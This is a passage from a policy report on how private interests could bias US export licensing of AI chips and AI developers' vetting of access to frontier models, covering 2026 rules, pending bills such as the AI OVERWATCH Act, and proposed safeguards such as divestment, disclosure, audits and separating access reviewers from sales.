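| 17 people smuggled chips or helped to | Charged, in six investigations |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under criminal investigation, and Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules |
| Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence | Suspected by US officials, according to news reports |
| Nvidia knowingly sold to smugglers | Huang denies it, and a Justice Department official says there is no evidence of wrongdoing |
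| Lutnick and his aides held up smuggling cases | Alleged by former officials, and at odds with the joint statement |
| Trump's shares influenced chip decisions | Not established, and the White House says he has no control over the holdings |

Lutnick is accused of interfering, which doesn't by itself mean he had a private interest. A Commerce Secretary might slow smuggling cases to avoid upsetting trade talks with China, or because he thinks the cases are weak. But a private interest would be hardest to detect in enforcement. A licensing decision leaves a dated record and involves other departments, while an official who never opens a case, or who keeps asking for more evidence, may leave nothing that an outsider could count.

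Weak enforcement can also turn good approvals into bad ones. Suppose officials approve a sale with a benefit B of 100, an 8% risk of misuse, and a loss L of 1,000 if misuse occurs. The country gains 20 on average. If buyers then learn that nobody pursues smugglers and the risk rises to 12%, the country loses 20 on average. The license record would stay the same, so a researcher studying approvals would still count the decision as sound.

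An inspector general could test the allegation by listing every smuggling case that was open in January 2025, with the date of each step and the name of anyone who delayed it. If cases involving other goods slowed as much, the likely cause is a staff shortage. If only Nvidia cases slowed, auditors would still have to separate trade policy from private interest, but they would know which decisions to ask about.

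### Confusion over an existing rule

Officials can also weaken a control by leaving its status unclear. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a data center elsewhere. The Biden administration's AI framework moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in 2025, and BIS then announced that it wouldn't enforce the framework. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that the older requirement had remained in force. Khalid calls the guidance an admission that Commerce had failed to enforce the restriction for more than a year.

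According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), data centers that received chips without a required license may keep using them until BIS says otherwise. The chips are now with buyers that BIS never reviewed, though there may be good reasons not to punish companies that misread a confusing rule.

### The November 2026 rule

The interim rule that BIS published on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for data centers that sell Chinese companies remote access to large amounts of computing power, and for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers whose headquarters or parent company is in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. An exporter would now generally need a license to sell such chips to a company like Megaspeed, so reviewers from several departments could examine the buyer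 before the sale.

The limit of 12 million units of processing performance applies to one data center or to several that are digitally linked, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting its chips between connected buildings. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licenses. BIS says the rule also formally rescinds the AI framework that the agency had stopped enforcing in May 2025.

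A fixed limit leaves officials less room for favors than a list of named companies like the one in the Emirati rule. But BIS can approve more capacity for individual data centers, and the requirement depends on what the exporter knows about its customers, so enforcement will matter as much as licensing. BIS will also have more applications to process, but the number of staff positions in its licensing division had barely changed in a decade.

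BIS put the rule into force a week after Jensen Huang resigned, without waiting for public comment. The scandal may have sped it up, though Morrison Foerster describes some of its changes as generally anticipated. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Moving the work away from Commerce could limit the influence of officials close to exporters. It could also exclude the specialists who would notice a loophole, and Commerce still has to enforce the rule.

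## Who decides on access to frontier models and rented computing power

A foreign company that wants to buy Nvidia's best chips often needs a license from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). To use a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, it usually needs only an account with the model's developer. For the strongest models, the developer's own staff decide who gets access, and the developer earns money when they approve a customer.

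### The law in December 2026

A developer can hand over a model's weights, or keep them on its own servers and answer requests over the internet. The AI framework of January 2025 controlled only the weights, and only for models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists two exemptions, for models whose weights anyone can download and for private models less powerful than the best downloadable ones.

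BIS stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 but left it in the regulations. GAO later ruled on whether that decision fell under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reads the ruling to mean that refusing to enforce a whole rule can count as a new rule, and it advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the framework. For 18 months, a developer that sent weights abroad without a license was relying on officials' promise not to enforce the framework, which they could have broken for a company they disliked. The November 2026 rule deleted the control on weights, but other export rules, such as those on blacklisted companies, still apply.

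Commerce can also restrict a single model without issuing a general rule. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for every customer to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, but it could presumably issue another.

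Renting chips over the internet was largely unregulated until November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS didn't count cloud computing services as exports. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS license remote access directly. BIS's November rule on data centers instead relies on hardware licenses. Morrison Foerster notes that an operator who bought chips for another purpose also needs a license if it later starts large-scale rentals to Chinese companies. The rule may not reach data centers inside the United States, because it covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and a domestic sale between two American companies is ordinarily none of these.

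Below the rule's threshold of about 760 H200 chips, the operator decides whom to serve. At $2.50 an hour per chip, 760 H200s rented all year would bring in about $17 million.

### The government's part in choosing users

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who chose the users |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations get access to Mythos | Anthropic |
| June 12 | Anthropic switches off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce, by barring foreigners |
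| Late June | A small group of US organizations regains Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with government approval |
| Late June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both Claude models | Anthropic again |
| July 9 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 | OpenAI |

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order that set out a voluntary procedure, described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The government tests a model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license.

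People involved disagree about how voluntary government approval of access to frontier models is. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, cites a person familiar with the plans as saying that developers would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official told CNBC that the companies alone decide when and to whom they release models. The official may be right about the law, since Just Security argues that a mandatory system would have needed statutory authority. But after Anthropic lost its two strongest models for 18 days, other developers had good reason to accept a government request.

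Critics with different politics reached similar conclusions. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as a de facto involuntary licensing system, and the liberal Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had finalized the detailed framework in August without releasing it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether developers may share models with other governments. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that companies left out of the White House's meetings did not know what the framework contained.

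This secrecy makes a private interest very hard to detect. An exporter knows the BIS deadlines, which departments review its application and how to appeal, but a security firm that the government keeps off a partner list may never learn that anyone considered it. An official who chose a company in which he owned shares would probably break section 208, because the choice concerns a specific party, but nobody outside the government could compare the list with his holdings.

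Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake, has published the most detailed account of the June order. It says that the letter gave no specifics, and that officials offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which exposed minor flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the order's withdrawal, he referred to a BIS evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed before the withdrawal to look for security risks and deal with them. Nothing public ties the order to anyone's private interest. A wish to help OpenAI is a possible motive, but a less likely one because the government asked OpenAI to restrict its own new model two weeks later.

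### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the public, with safeguards that block risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer of these safeguards and is available only to organizations Anthropic has vetted. Security teams apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program.

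Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* gives examples of work that qualifies for its cyber program, such as checking whether a software flaw can be exploited or testing a system's defenses with its owner's permission. The program has three levels of access. Businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan or its pay-as-you-go developer service can apply for any level, while subscribers to other plans can apply only for the one called Defense Access. A customer's plan therefore affects which levels it can apply for, though the developer service isn't limited to customers who spend a lot.

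Anthropic's staff judge the applications, and the model's official page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes no way to appeal a refusal. The page does say that Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, a check that export officials lack. If a customer turns out to be dangerous, Anthropic can cut off access the same day, whereas BIS can't recall a shipment of chips. A biased approval should therefore do less lasting harm, although an attacker can do a great deal of harm with a few days' access.

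Anthropic also chooses the partners for Project Glasswing, which gives organizations Mythos models to find and fix flaws in important software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the number of partners at about 200 in June. The new partners are in 15 countries, and Anthropic declined to name them. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic is working with US government partners to expand the project and is focusing on critical infrastructure operators with strong security.

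OpenAI has a similar pair of programs. Daybreak is its consortium of partners for cybersecurity models, and Trusted Access for Cyber takes applications from individuals and companies. Liu, a user who enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber and then applied to Anthropic's program, calls the two similar in the blog post *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. When OpenAI launched its program in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity online, and a company could ask its OpenAI representative to enroll a whole team. For a paying customer, the representative is the person who already handles its account.

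### What the companies and officials stand to gain

A developer is in business to earn revenue, whereas a licensing official is not supposed to have a financial stake in an exporter, so the cut-off model needs a small change. Suppose again that granting access brings the public a benefit of 100 and that misuse would cause the public a loss of 1,000, which makes 10% the highest acceptable risk of misuse. The developer receives only 30 of the benefit, as revenue, and bears only part of the loss, through lawsuits, lost customers and tighter regulation. If its part of the loss is 200, it will accept risks up to 30/200, or 15%. If its part is 400, it will accept risks only up to 7.5% and turn away some customers whom the public would want it to serve.

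A stock market listing could push a developer to widen access to its models or to restrict it, since investors reward growth and punish scandals. Particle News' *Anthropic expands restricted Mythos access to roughly 150–200 organizations* reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing the day before it announced access for 150 new organizations. The dates alone are weak evidence that one decision influenced the other, because preparing a listing and vetting that many partners take weeks or months.

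Revenue from any one user is usually small. At the Mythos 5.2 price of $40 per million tokens (short pieces of text that a model produces), a billion tokens a month costs $40,000. Existing relationships are worth more. CNBC notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have often included major business customers among their early users. Amazon and Google, which own large stakes in Anthropic, were among the first Glasswing partners. But they also run much of the world's computing infrastructure, so an impartial judge would probably have chosen them too.

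Some investors in AI developers come from countries whose companies may apply for access. Sheikh Tahnoon's fund MGX invested in OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI is working with G42 on a data center in Abu Dhabi. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025. That July, *Wired* published a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators but that the company could accept it without giving the investors power over its decisions. The gift and valuation experiments suggest that people can favor a benefactor who has no formal power over them. No public evidence shows that either company has treated Emirati or Qatari applicants more leniently.

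Officials can also hold stakes in AI firms. David Sacks worked on AI policy at the White House under ethics waivers. He had left that post by July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model close to the leading American ones. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote of American restrictions. An investor in AI companies can gain from looser rules, but many people without such investments make the same argument against restrictions.

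### The World Liberty model venture

World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company, works with WorldClaw, a Hong Kong-based reseller of AI models. *Trump crypto firm backs venture offering AI from restricted Chinese companies* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Dunya News, found that Chinese companies had developed 43 of the 90 models on WorldClaw's website. The rest include models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers can pay with World Liberty's tokens, and the Trumps receive part of the interest on the reserves behind its stablecoin, USD1. The president's two eldest sons have promoted WorldClaw, and a World Liberty executive has advised it.

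InternetUA's *Компанія Трампа заробляє на китайських ШІ-технологіях, обмежених у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, puts the family's stake in World Liberty at 38%. It also reports that one of the Chinese developers, Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's blacklist, which restricts what Americans may export to Z.ai but doesn't stop anyone from selling Z.ai's models. Reuters found nothing illegal in the arrangement.

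White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly said "there are no conflicts of interest" and the president acts only in the public's interest. World Liberty called WorldClaw an independent company and said large American firms also offer Chinese models. WorldClaw said it helps American AI companies reach users abroad.

Reuters couldn't establish how much the family has earned from WorldClaw, and the amount may be small. If customers held an average of $10 million in USD1 and the reserves earned 4%, the interest would be $400,000 a year, and the family's 38% share would be about $150,000. By the usual definition this is still a conflict of interest, because the administration decides how to treat Chinese AI companies, and a ban on their models could remove nearly half of WorldClaw's catalog. No known decision has favored the venture. Developers also have less control over who uses their models when a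 reseller like WorldClaw provides access, because they depend on the reseller to screen users.

### Outside evaluators

Since October 2026, six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, have had access to Anthropic similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

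OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and so owns part of it.

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That may well be true, but readers can't check it. Unlike bank examiners, METR also has no legal right to be inside the company it assesses, so Anthropic can ask it to leave.

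METR's published work on Anthropic has dealt with the risks and abilities of its models. An evaluator could find that Mythos is dangerous in the wrong hands without examining who Anthropic gave access to or which applicants it turned away.

### The missing statistics

No published study compares how developers treat applicants with and without ties to them, so there is no statistical evidence yet on bias in access to AI models. Outsiders can't do such a study because even a complete list of accepted partners doesn't show who was refused.

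A researcher with access to the applications could fairly easily detect a large gap in acceptance rates between big customers and other applicants. If a developer accepted 70% of applicants that were already big customers and 50% of the others, about 95 applicants of each kind would give the researcher an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The gap would be harder to interpret, because even an honest reviewer would accept more big customers, which tend to have larger security teams and better paperwork. The researcher would need to compare applicants with similar security records, or ask reviewers to judge copies of the same applications with the customer's name and spending removed.

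## Safeguards for decisions on compute and model access

Each safeguard blocks only some of the ways a private interest can affect a security review. An official who has sold their shares may still hope for a job in the industry, and a cooling-off period doesn't address a relative's business. Nobody has tested these safeguards on AI chip licenses, so the evidence comes from arms sales, tariff exemptions, other agencies and laboratory experiments. Several bills in Congress would introduce some of these safeguards. The most advanced, the AI OVERWATCH Act, was close to becoming law in early December 2026.

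### Divestment and recusal

Officials with a financial stake in a decision can divest, which removes their private gain, or recuse themselves. Section 208 already requires most officials who own shares in an exporter to do one or the other, unless they get a waiver. A stricter law would end waivers for anyone who helps decide on a named exporter or buyer, count adult children's businesses as conflicts of interest, and require the president to divest too.

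No published study compares officials' decisions before and after they sold a conflicting asset. In experiments, people who learned which side they were on only after reading the case file settled more often than those who knew beforehand, which suggests that officials should sell before their first briefing, not just before the final decision. Selling can't undo loyalty to a former client, so the remedy for that conflict is recusal.

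Recusal works only if colleagues know which cases to keep from the official. Charles Faulkner, a former Raytheon lobbyist, had signed an ethics pledge but still attended a meeting about stalled arms sales. Recusal can also leave the decision to a subordinate who knows what the recused official wants. Sending the case to another department would avoid this.

Officials can lose money by divesting, though tax law lets them postpone capital gains tax if they move the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds. The government would lose some expertise if it stopped granting conflict-of-interest waivers. Without a waiver, David Sacks would have had to sell hundreds of AI-related investments before negotiating the Emirati chip agreement, and he might have turned the job down.

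Diversified funds are a weak remedy for conflicts of interest when officials are very rich. If Nvidia makes up 8% of an index, someone with $500 million in an index fund has $40 million in Nvidia. Holding government bonds, or a fund that excludes chipmakers, would remove that stake.

Officials can also sell an asset to a friend who will sell it back later, or take months to sell, as Steve Witkoff did with World Liberty. A law could bar officials from related decisions until an ethics office confirms the sale, which would give them a reason to sell quickly.

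Divestment is a better remedy than recusal for a president, because he can't easily recuse himself but can still make every decision after selling his shares. Representative Angie Craig's *Presidential Conflicts of Interest Accountability Act*, introduced in January 2026 as H.R. 7207, would make the president and vice president disclose their financial interests and sell any that pose a potential conflict. A bill from the Office of Rep. Raskin (2026) would bar senior officials from accepting foreign payments, let Congress sue over foreign emoluments, and give the Office of Government Ethics enforcement powers.

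Neither bill is law, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The president could veto any successor bill, and courts would probably have to decide whether Congress may impose such a condition on him. A rule limited to the president's own property would also not cover his sons' shares in World Liberty.

### Sworn disclosure by applicants

US arms export rules already require companies to disclose some payments. Congress passed the underlying law in 1976, after Lockheed admitted paying foreign officials to win aircraft orders. According to a State Department notice in the Federal Register (2026), an applicant must report whether it or its vendors have paid, offered or agreed to pay $5,000 or more in political contributions, or $100,000 or more in fees or commissions, in connection with a sale. Under the notice, payments include gifts, loans, donations and payments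 in kind. The rules cover vendors that supply goods worth $500,000 or more.

A similar form for AI chips would require disclosure of payments to American officials and their families. Reviewers in every department would then learn of business deals that only the people involved might otherwise know about. A false answer would itself be a crime, and it would be much easier to prove than a favor given in return for money. In the Druyun case, investigators needed her confession to learn why she had favored Boeing.

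The disclosure experiments are a reason for caution, but a Defense Department analyst can check the exporter's claims against other evidence, which most people in the experiments could not do. The analyst would also be reading a statement from the exporter rather than from a colleague trying to win the argument.

The form would add little work for exporters. If BIS handles 30,000 applications a year and each form takes half an hour, exporters would spend about 15,000 hours on it, roughly a year's work for eight people. Requiring it only for large sales would reduce that time.

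Copying the arms rule word for word would miss the payments that matter most in the Emirati case, for four reasons:

- The arms rule defines a political contribution as a payment to a foreign candidate, party, government or official, so it doesn't cover the family of an American president.
- It covers the applicant and its vendors. The applicant for a chip license is usually an American seller, while the money for World Liberty came from the buyer's side.
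- It covers payments made "in respect of" a sale. An investment in a cryptocurrency firm has no stated connection with chips.
- A payment may come well before the application, so the form has to look back several years.

In June 2026, a House member submitted an amendment to the House Rules Committee on Emirati investments in Trump family businesses since January 20, 2025. Aryam had signed its World Liberty deal four days before that date.

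A better form would require the buyer, and whoever controls it, to list every payment or investment above a fixed amount over the past five years, whatever its purpose. American prosecutors may be unable to reach a foreign buyer who lies, but BIS could cancel the license and refuse later ones, though it couldn't recover chips already delivered.

### Written assessments, and reasons for overruling them

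Career staff could write down their assessment of a sale before any political appointee sees the file, and an appointee who disagreed would have to sign a statement of reasons. This wouldn't prevent favors, but it would leave evidence of them. In the steel tariff program, senior officials could change a staff recommendation without recording why, so auditors couldn't later tell whether a change was a favor or a correction.

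The cut-off model can help determine what the reasons should cover. Suppose staff put the risk of misuse at 15%, the benefit at 100 and the possible loss at 1,000, and recommend refusal. An appointee who approves the sale must think that the risk is below 10%, the benefit is above 150, or the loss is below about 670, and would state which. If the same appointee then refused a buyer with a 12% risk and a similar benefit, auditors could ask why the first buyer was approved and the second was not.

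Departments that recommend denial already have to give reasons, so appointees would take on a duty that staff have now. This would add little work in routine cases, where no one is overruled. Staff might write more cautiously if they expected publication, so the assessments should go to the other departments, auditors and congressional committees, but not to the public.

An appointee can avoid overruling staff by not deciding. In a 2026 survey of exporters, several said their applications for China seemed to wait at the final stage for guidance from the head of BIS. A missed deadline should therefore require a signed explanation too. Changes to license conditions should require one as well, because GAO found that BIS had removed conditions the other departments had agreed on. Appointees could still press staff to write the assessment they want, and only a protected way for staff to record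 dissent would help with that.

### Notice to Congress and the AI OVERWATCH Act

Presidents appoint the officials who run most of these safeguards, so a check on the president's own interests has to come from outside the executive branch. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a role in chip exports. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, said he wanted Congress to oversee chips "just as it does with arms sales", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025).

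The original House text of the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would require BIS to send two congressional committees each license application to export advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela at least 30 days before approving it. BIS would have to name the buyer and quantity, certify that enforceable measures keep the chips from helping a foreign military, and include the analysis behind that certification. Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution, which would get fast-track consideration in both chambers.

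The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren introduced with four colleagues in April, is stricter in some ways. BIS would have to certify that the government has no information that the buyer has ever supported the Chinese military, even indirectly. That would be hard to certify for approved buyers such as Tencent and Alibaba, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, though both deny it. The Senate bill does not provide for a vote to block a sale, so it would give Congress information but no special procedure for acting on it.

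The Senate text also bans the most powerful chips outright for these countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 21,000, above the H200's roughly 15,800. It drops to 4,800 for chips first sold after January 1, 2026, to keep Nvidia from designing another chip just below the limit, as it did with the H20. A ban is the surest protection against private interests because it leaves no decision for them to influence, but it also stops some harmless sales. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, adds that a ban can outlast the reasons for it, and would prefer notice and review for the top chips too.

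#### The veto

A president who wants a sale can veto a resolution against it, and Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a joint resolution. The House text on chips makes blocking a sale even harder, because Congress must enact its resolution within 30 days. The Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill, so both chambers would have to pass the resolution in about two and a half weeks and still leave time to override a veto.

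Notifying Congress of a deal can be useful even if the vote to block it fails. In June 2025, the arms sales procedure let senators raise the Emirati crypto deal during a debate and vote, and Senator Murphy alleged in the Congressional Record that Trump's son and Witkoff's son had asked the Emirates to invest $2 billion in the family's stablecoin business. Chip approvals have no such procedure. After the sale of the World Liberty stake became public, senators could only make speeches and propose a resolution condemning the approvals. One speech in the Congressional Record (2026) alleged that the approvals were no coincidence. Warren introduced the resolution on February 5, 2026, and it has made no progress since.

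Much of Congress's influence over arms sales comes from informal holds. Committee leaders can place these during a confidential preview, usually 20 to 40 days long, before formal notice. But holds are only a custom, and the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms for Israel despite one in February 2025. The Center for American Progress reports that it did the same with a $1.4 billion sale to the Emirates that May. Khawam doubts that such a custom would develop for chips, because the act is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose.

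Congress could avoid the veto problem by requiring its approval for a sale, so that inaction blocks it. A 2025 bill by Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi would do this for advanced chips to China. According to Congress.wiki, a bill tracker, each shipment would need clearance from the Commerce Department and a joint resolution of Congress. But Congress could hardly pass a law for each of the 100 H200 applications BIS expects a year, so this approach suits only a few very large deals. It would also shift lobbying to members of Congress, some of whom own Nvidia shares.

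#### Where the bills stand

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. David Sacks agreed with a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential authority. Khawam describes about a dozen conservative influencers who attacked the bill within two days in very similar posts, two of which contained the same typing error. Nobody has publicly established who organized the campaign, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed any connection to it.

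In July, Senate leaders put the AI OVERWATCH Act into the annual defense bill. The new version shortened the ban on top chips from two years to 18 months, according to a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). Banks presented the act as support for Trump's policy in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that the package would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

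| Proposal | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban top chips to China for 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | Due to be in the defense bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad | Due to be in the defense bill, not yet law |
| H.R. 5022 | Require a law from Congress for each advanced chip shipment to China | Introduced in August 2025, not law |
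| H.R. 7207 | Make the president and vice president sell conflicting assets | Referred to two committees in January 2026, not law |

The defense bill still needs final votes and the president's signature. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said no further limits on older Nvidia chips for China were needed, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Congress also removed Banks's earlier chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the 2025 defense bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. But Trump would find a defense bill hard to veto, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. He vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

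The act would not have covered the Emirates, because its list of countries includes no Gulf state. Its exemption for trusted American companies would let them send chips to most other countries without a license. The exemption is better designed than BIS's list of named firms in the Emirates, because any American company that met published standards could apply. One standard limits ownership from countries of concern to 10%, but Emirati investors wouldn't count toward that limit.

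### Publishing decisions and auditing them

BIS could publish every decision after a delay of perhaps six months, listing the type of chip, the quantity, the buyer's country, how long the decision took and whether an appointee overruled staff. This would make favors easier to see and let exporters compare their treatment with others'. The evidence that it would prevent favors is weak, because USTR published its tariff decisions and still seems to have favored donors.

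Publishing a list of refusals could show China what American intelligence knows about a buyer. Leaving out buyers' names would reduce this risk, and auditors could see the full list. Officials could still avoid publication by replacing licenses with a general rule, as BIS did for G42 in July 2026, so the list should also include companies named in such rules.

#### How many decisions it takes to see a bias

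Published decisions let researchers compare approval rates between applicants with and without a tie to an official. Suppose officials approve 15% of applications without such a tie and 19% of those with one, a gap like the one Fotak and colleagues found for donors in the China tariff program. The number of decisions that a researcher needs in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

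where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p₁ = 0.15 and p₂ = 0.19, the bracket is 0.2814 and the squared gap is 0.0016, so n is about 1,400. The next table applies the same method to other gaps. The last column assumes 100 decisions a year, which is what BIS expected under its H200 rule, split equally between the two groups.

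| Approval rates compared | Decisions needed in each group | Years to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 19% | About 1,400 | 28 |
| 15% and 25% | About 250 | 5 |
| 15% and 30% | About 120 | 2.4 |
| 50% and 54% | About 2,450 | 49 |

Statistical monitoring can't detect bias in H200 licensing unless the bias is very large, but it could work for BIS as a whole. The agency processed a little over 30,000 applications in 2025. If 1% of these involved an official with a tie to the applicant, there would be about 300 such cases a year. Because the comparison group would be so large, about 760 cases with a tie would be enough to detect a four-point gap in approval rates, and BIS would reach that number in about two and a half years. A gap would still not prove favoritism, because exporters with ties to officials may sell safer goods or write better applications.

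Auditors should examine every deal above a fixed amount of processing power, because a small random sample of licenses would probably miss the largest ones. If ten deals a year account for most of the advanced chips, for example, auditors who draw 1% of all licenses at random have about a 90% chance of missing all ten. They should also examine every case in which the applicant disclosed a payment or an appointee overruled staff. For each deal or case, they should establish who knew of any private interest and when, and compare the terms with those for similar buyers. A random sample of routine licenses would still be useful for finding broken procedures.

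Inspectors general already have access to the files, but the president can remove these officials. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is better protected because only Congress can remove its head. Officials can still delay auditors, redact their reports or ignore their advice. A fixed list of events that trigger an audit would at least prevent anyone from quietly deciding not to start one.

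### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes a future job with an exporter less valuable to an official. Studies of the revolving door give these periods modest support at best, partly because officials keep their pay just below the threshold for the US ban. A ban for licensing officers should therefore depend on which cases they handled rather than their salary. It should also cover behind-the-scenes advice and jobs with the law firms and consultancies that prepare license applications.

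De Chiara and Schwarz propose restricting only lenient experts. For licenses, this would bar an official who approved an exporter's sale from working for that exporter, but not one who refused it. That protects careful officials, but it also gives officials who want to keep a job option open a reason to refuse a good sale. Extending the ban to every exporter whose cases an official handled would remove that incentive, though it would keep more experts from the jobs they know best. Either ban could make recruitment harder at an agency that exporters say already lacks people who understand semiconductors.

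BIS could also reduce the value of hiring its former officials without restricting anyone. In the survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, several firms said they had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, this puts smaller companies at a disadvantage. If BIS automatically sent status updates to every applicant, firms would no longer need connections to get this information.

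### Companies that decide who gets a model

Government ethics rules don't apply to staff at AI developers who vet users of frontier models. Similar safeguards can work inside a company, but the main source of bias there is customers and revenue rather than shares and family businesses.

The most important safeguard is to separate reviewers from sales. Ending sales commissions for the account manager who vets a customer would not be enough, because even the flat-fee advisers in the valuation experiments leaned toward their clients. The reviewer should work in another team, under a manager who has no sales target, and should ideally see the application without the customer's name or spending. Hiding these details won't always work, since a hospital network or a power company may be easy to recognize. A separate team will also know less about the customer than the account manager does, so it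 should be able to send the account manager written questions.

Publishing the criteria for access makes it harder for a decision-maker to invent a reason to accept a favored customer. Anthropic already publishes some of the criteria for its cyber program. Publishing every criterion would help an attacker write a convincing application, so a developer could publish what applicants must prove and keep private how it detects false claims.

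A log should record every refusal with its reason, because acceptance rates cannot be compared without the refusals. It should also record every exception with the name of the executive who approved it, because an exception from the chief executive is the easiest way around an independent reviewer. Refused applicants should be able to appeal to someone other than the first reviewer. Bias can lead to refusals as well as approvals, so appeals would most help the company's competitors and critics.

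Outside auditors could then compare the log with the company's customer and investor lists. METR and the other evaluators already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could do this if their contracts covered it, but a rival shouldn't own part of the auditor. A company could also hide a favor by giving a customer early access as a "partner" outside the normal program, so the log has to include partners. If officials help choose the partners, as they did under the June 2026 executive order, the log should also include their recusals and objections.

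Cloud companies that rent out chips could follow the same practice. The Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would require trusted American companies to vet their customers and pass an annual "audit or attestation". Allowing attestation would defeat the purpose of the requirement, because a company could vouch for itself.

### Delay, expertise, secrecy and speed

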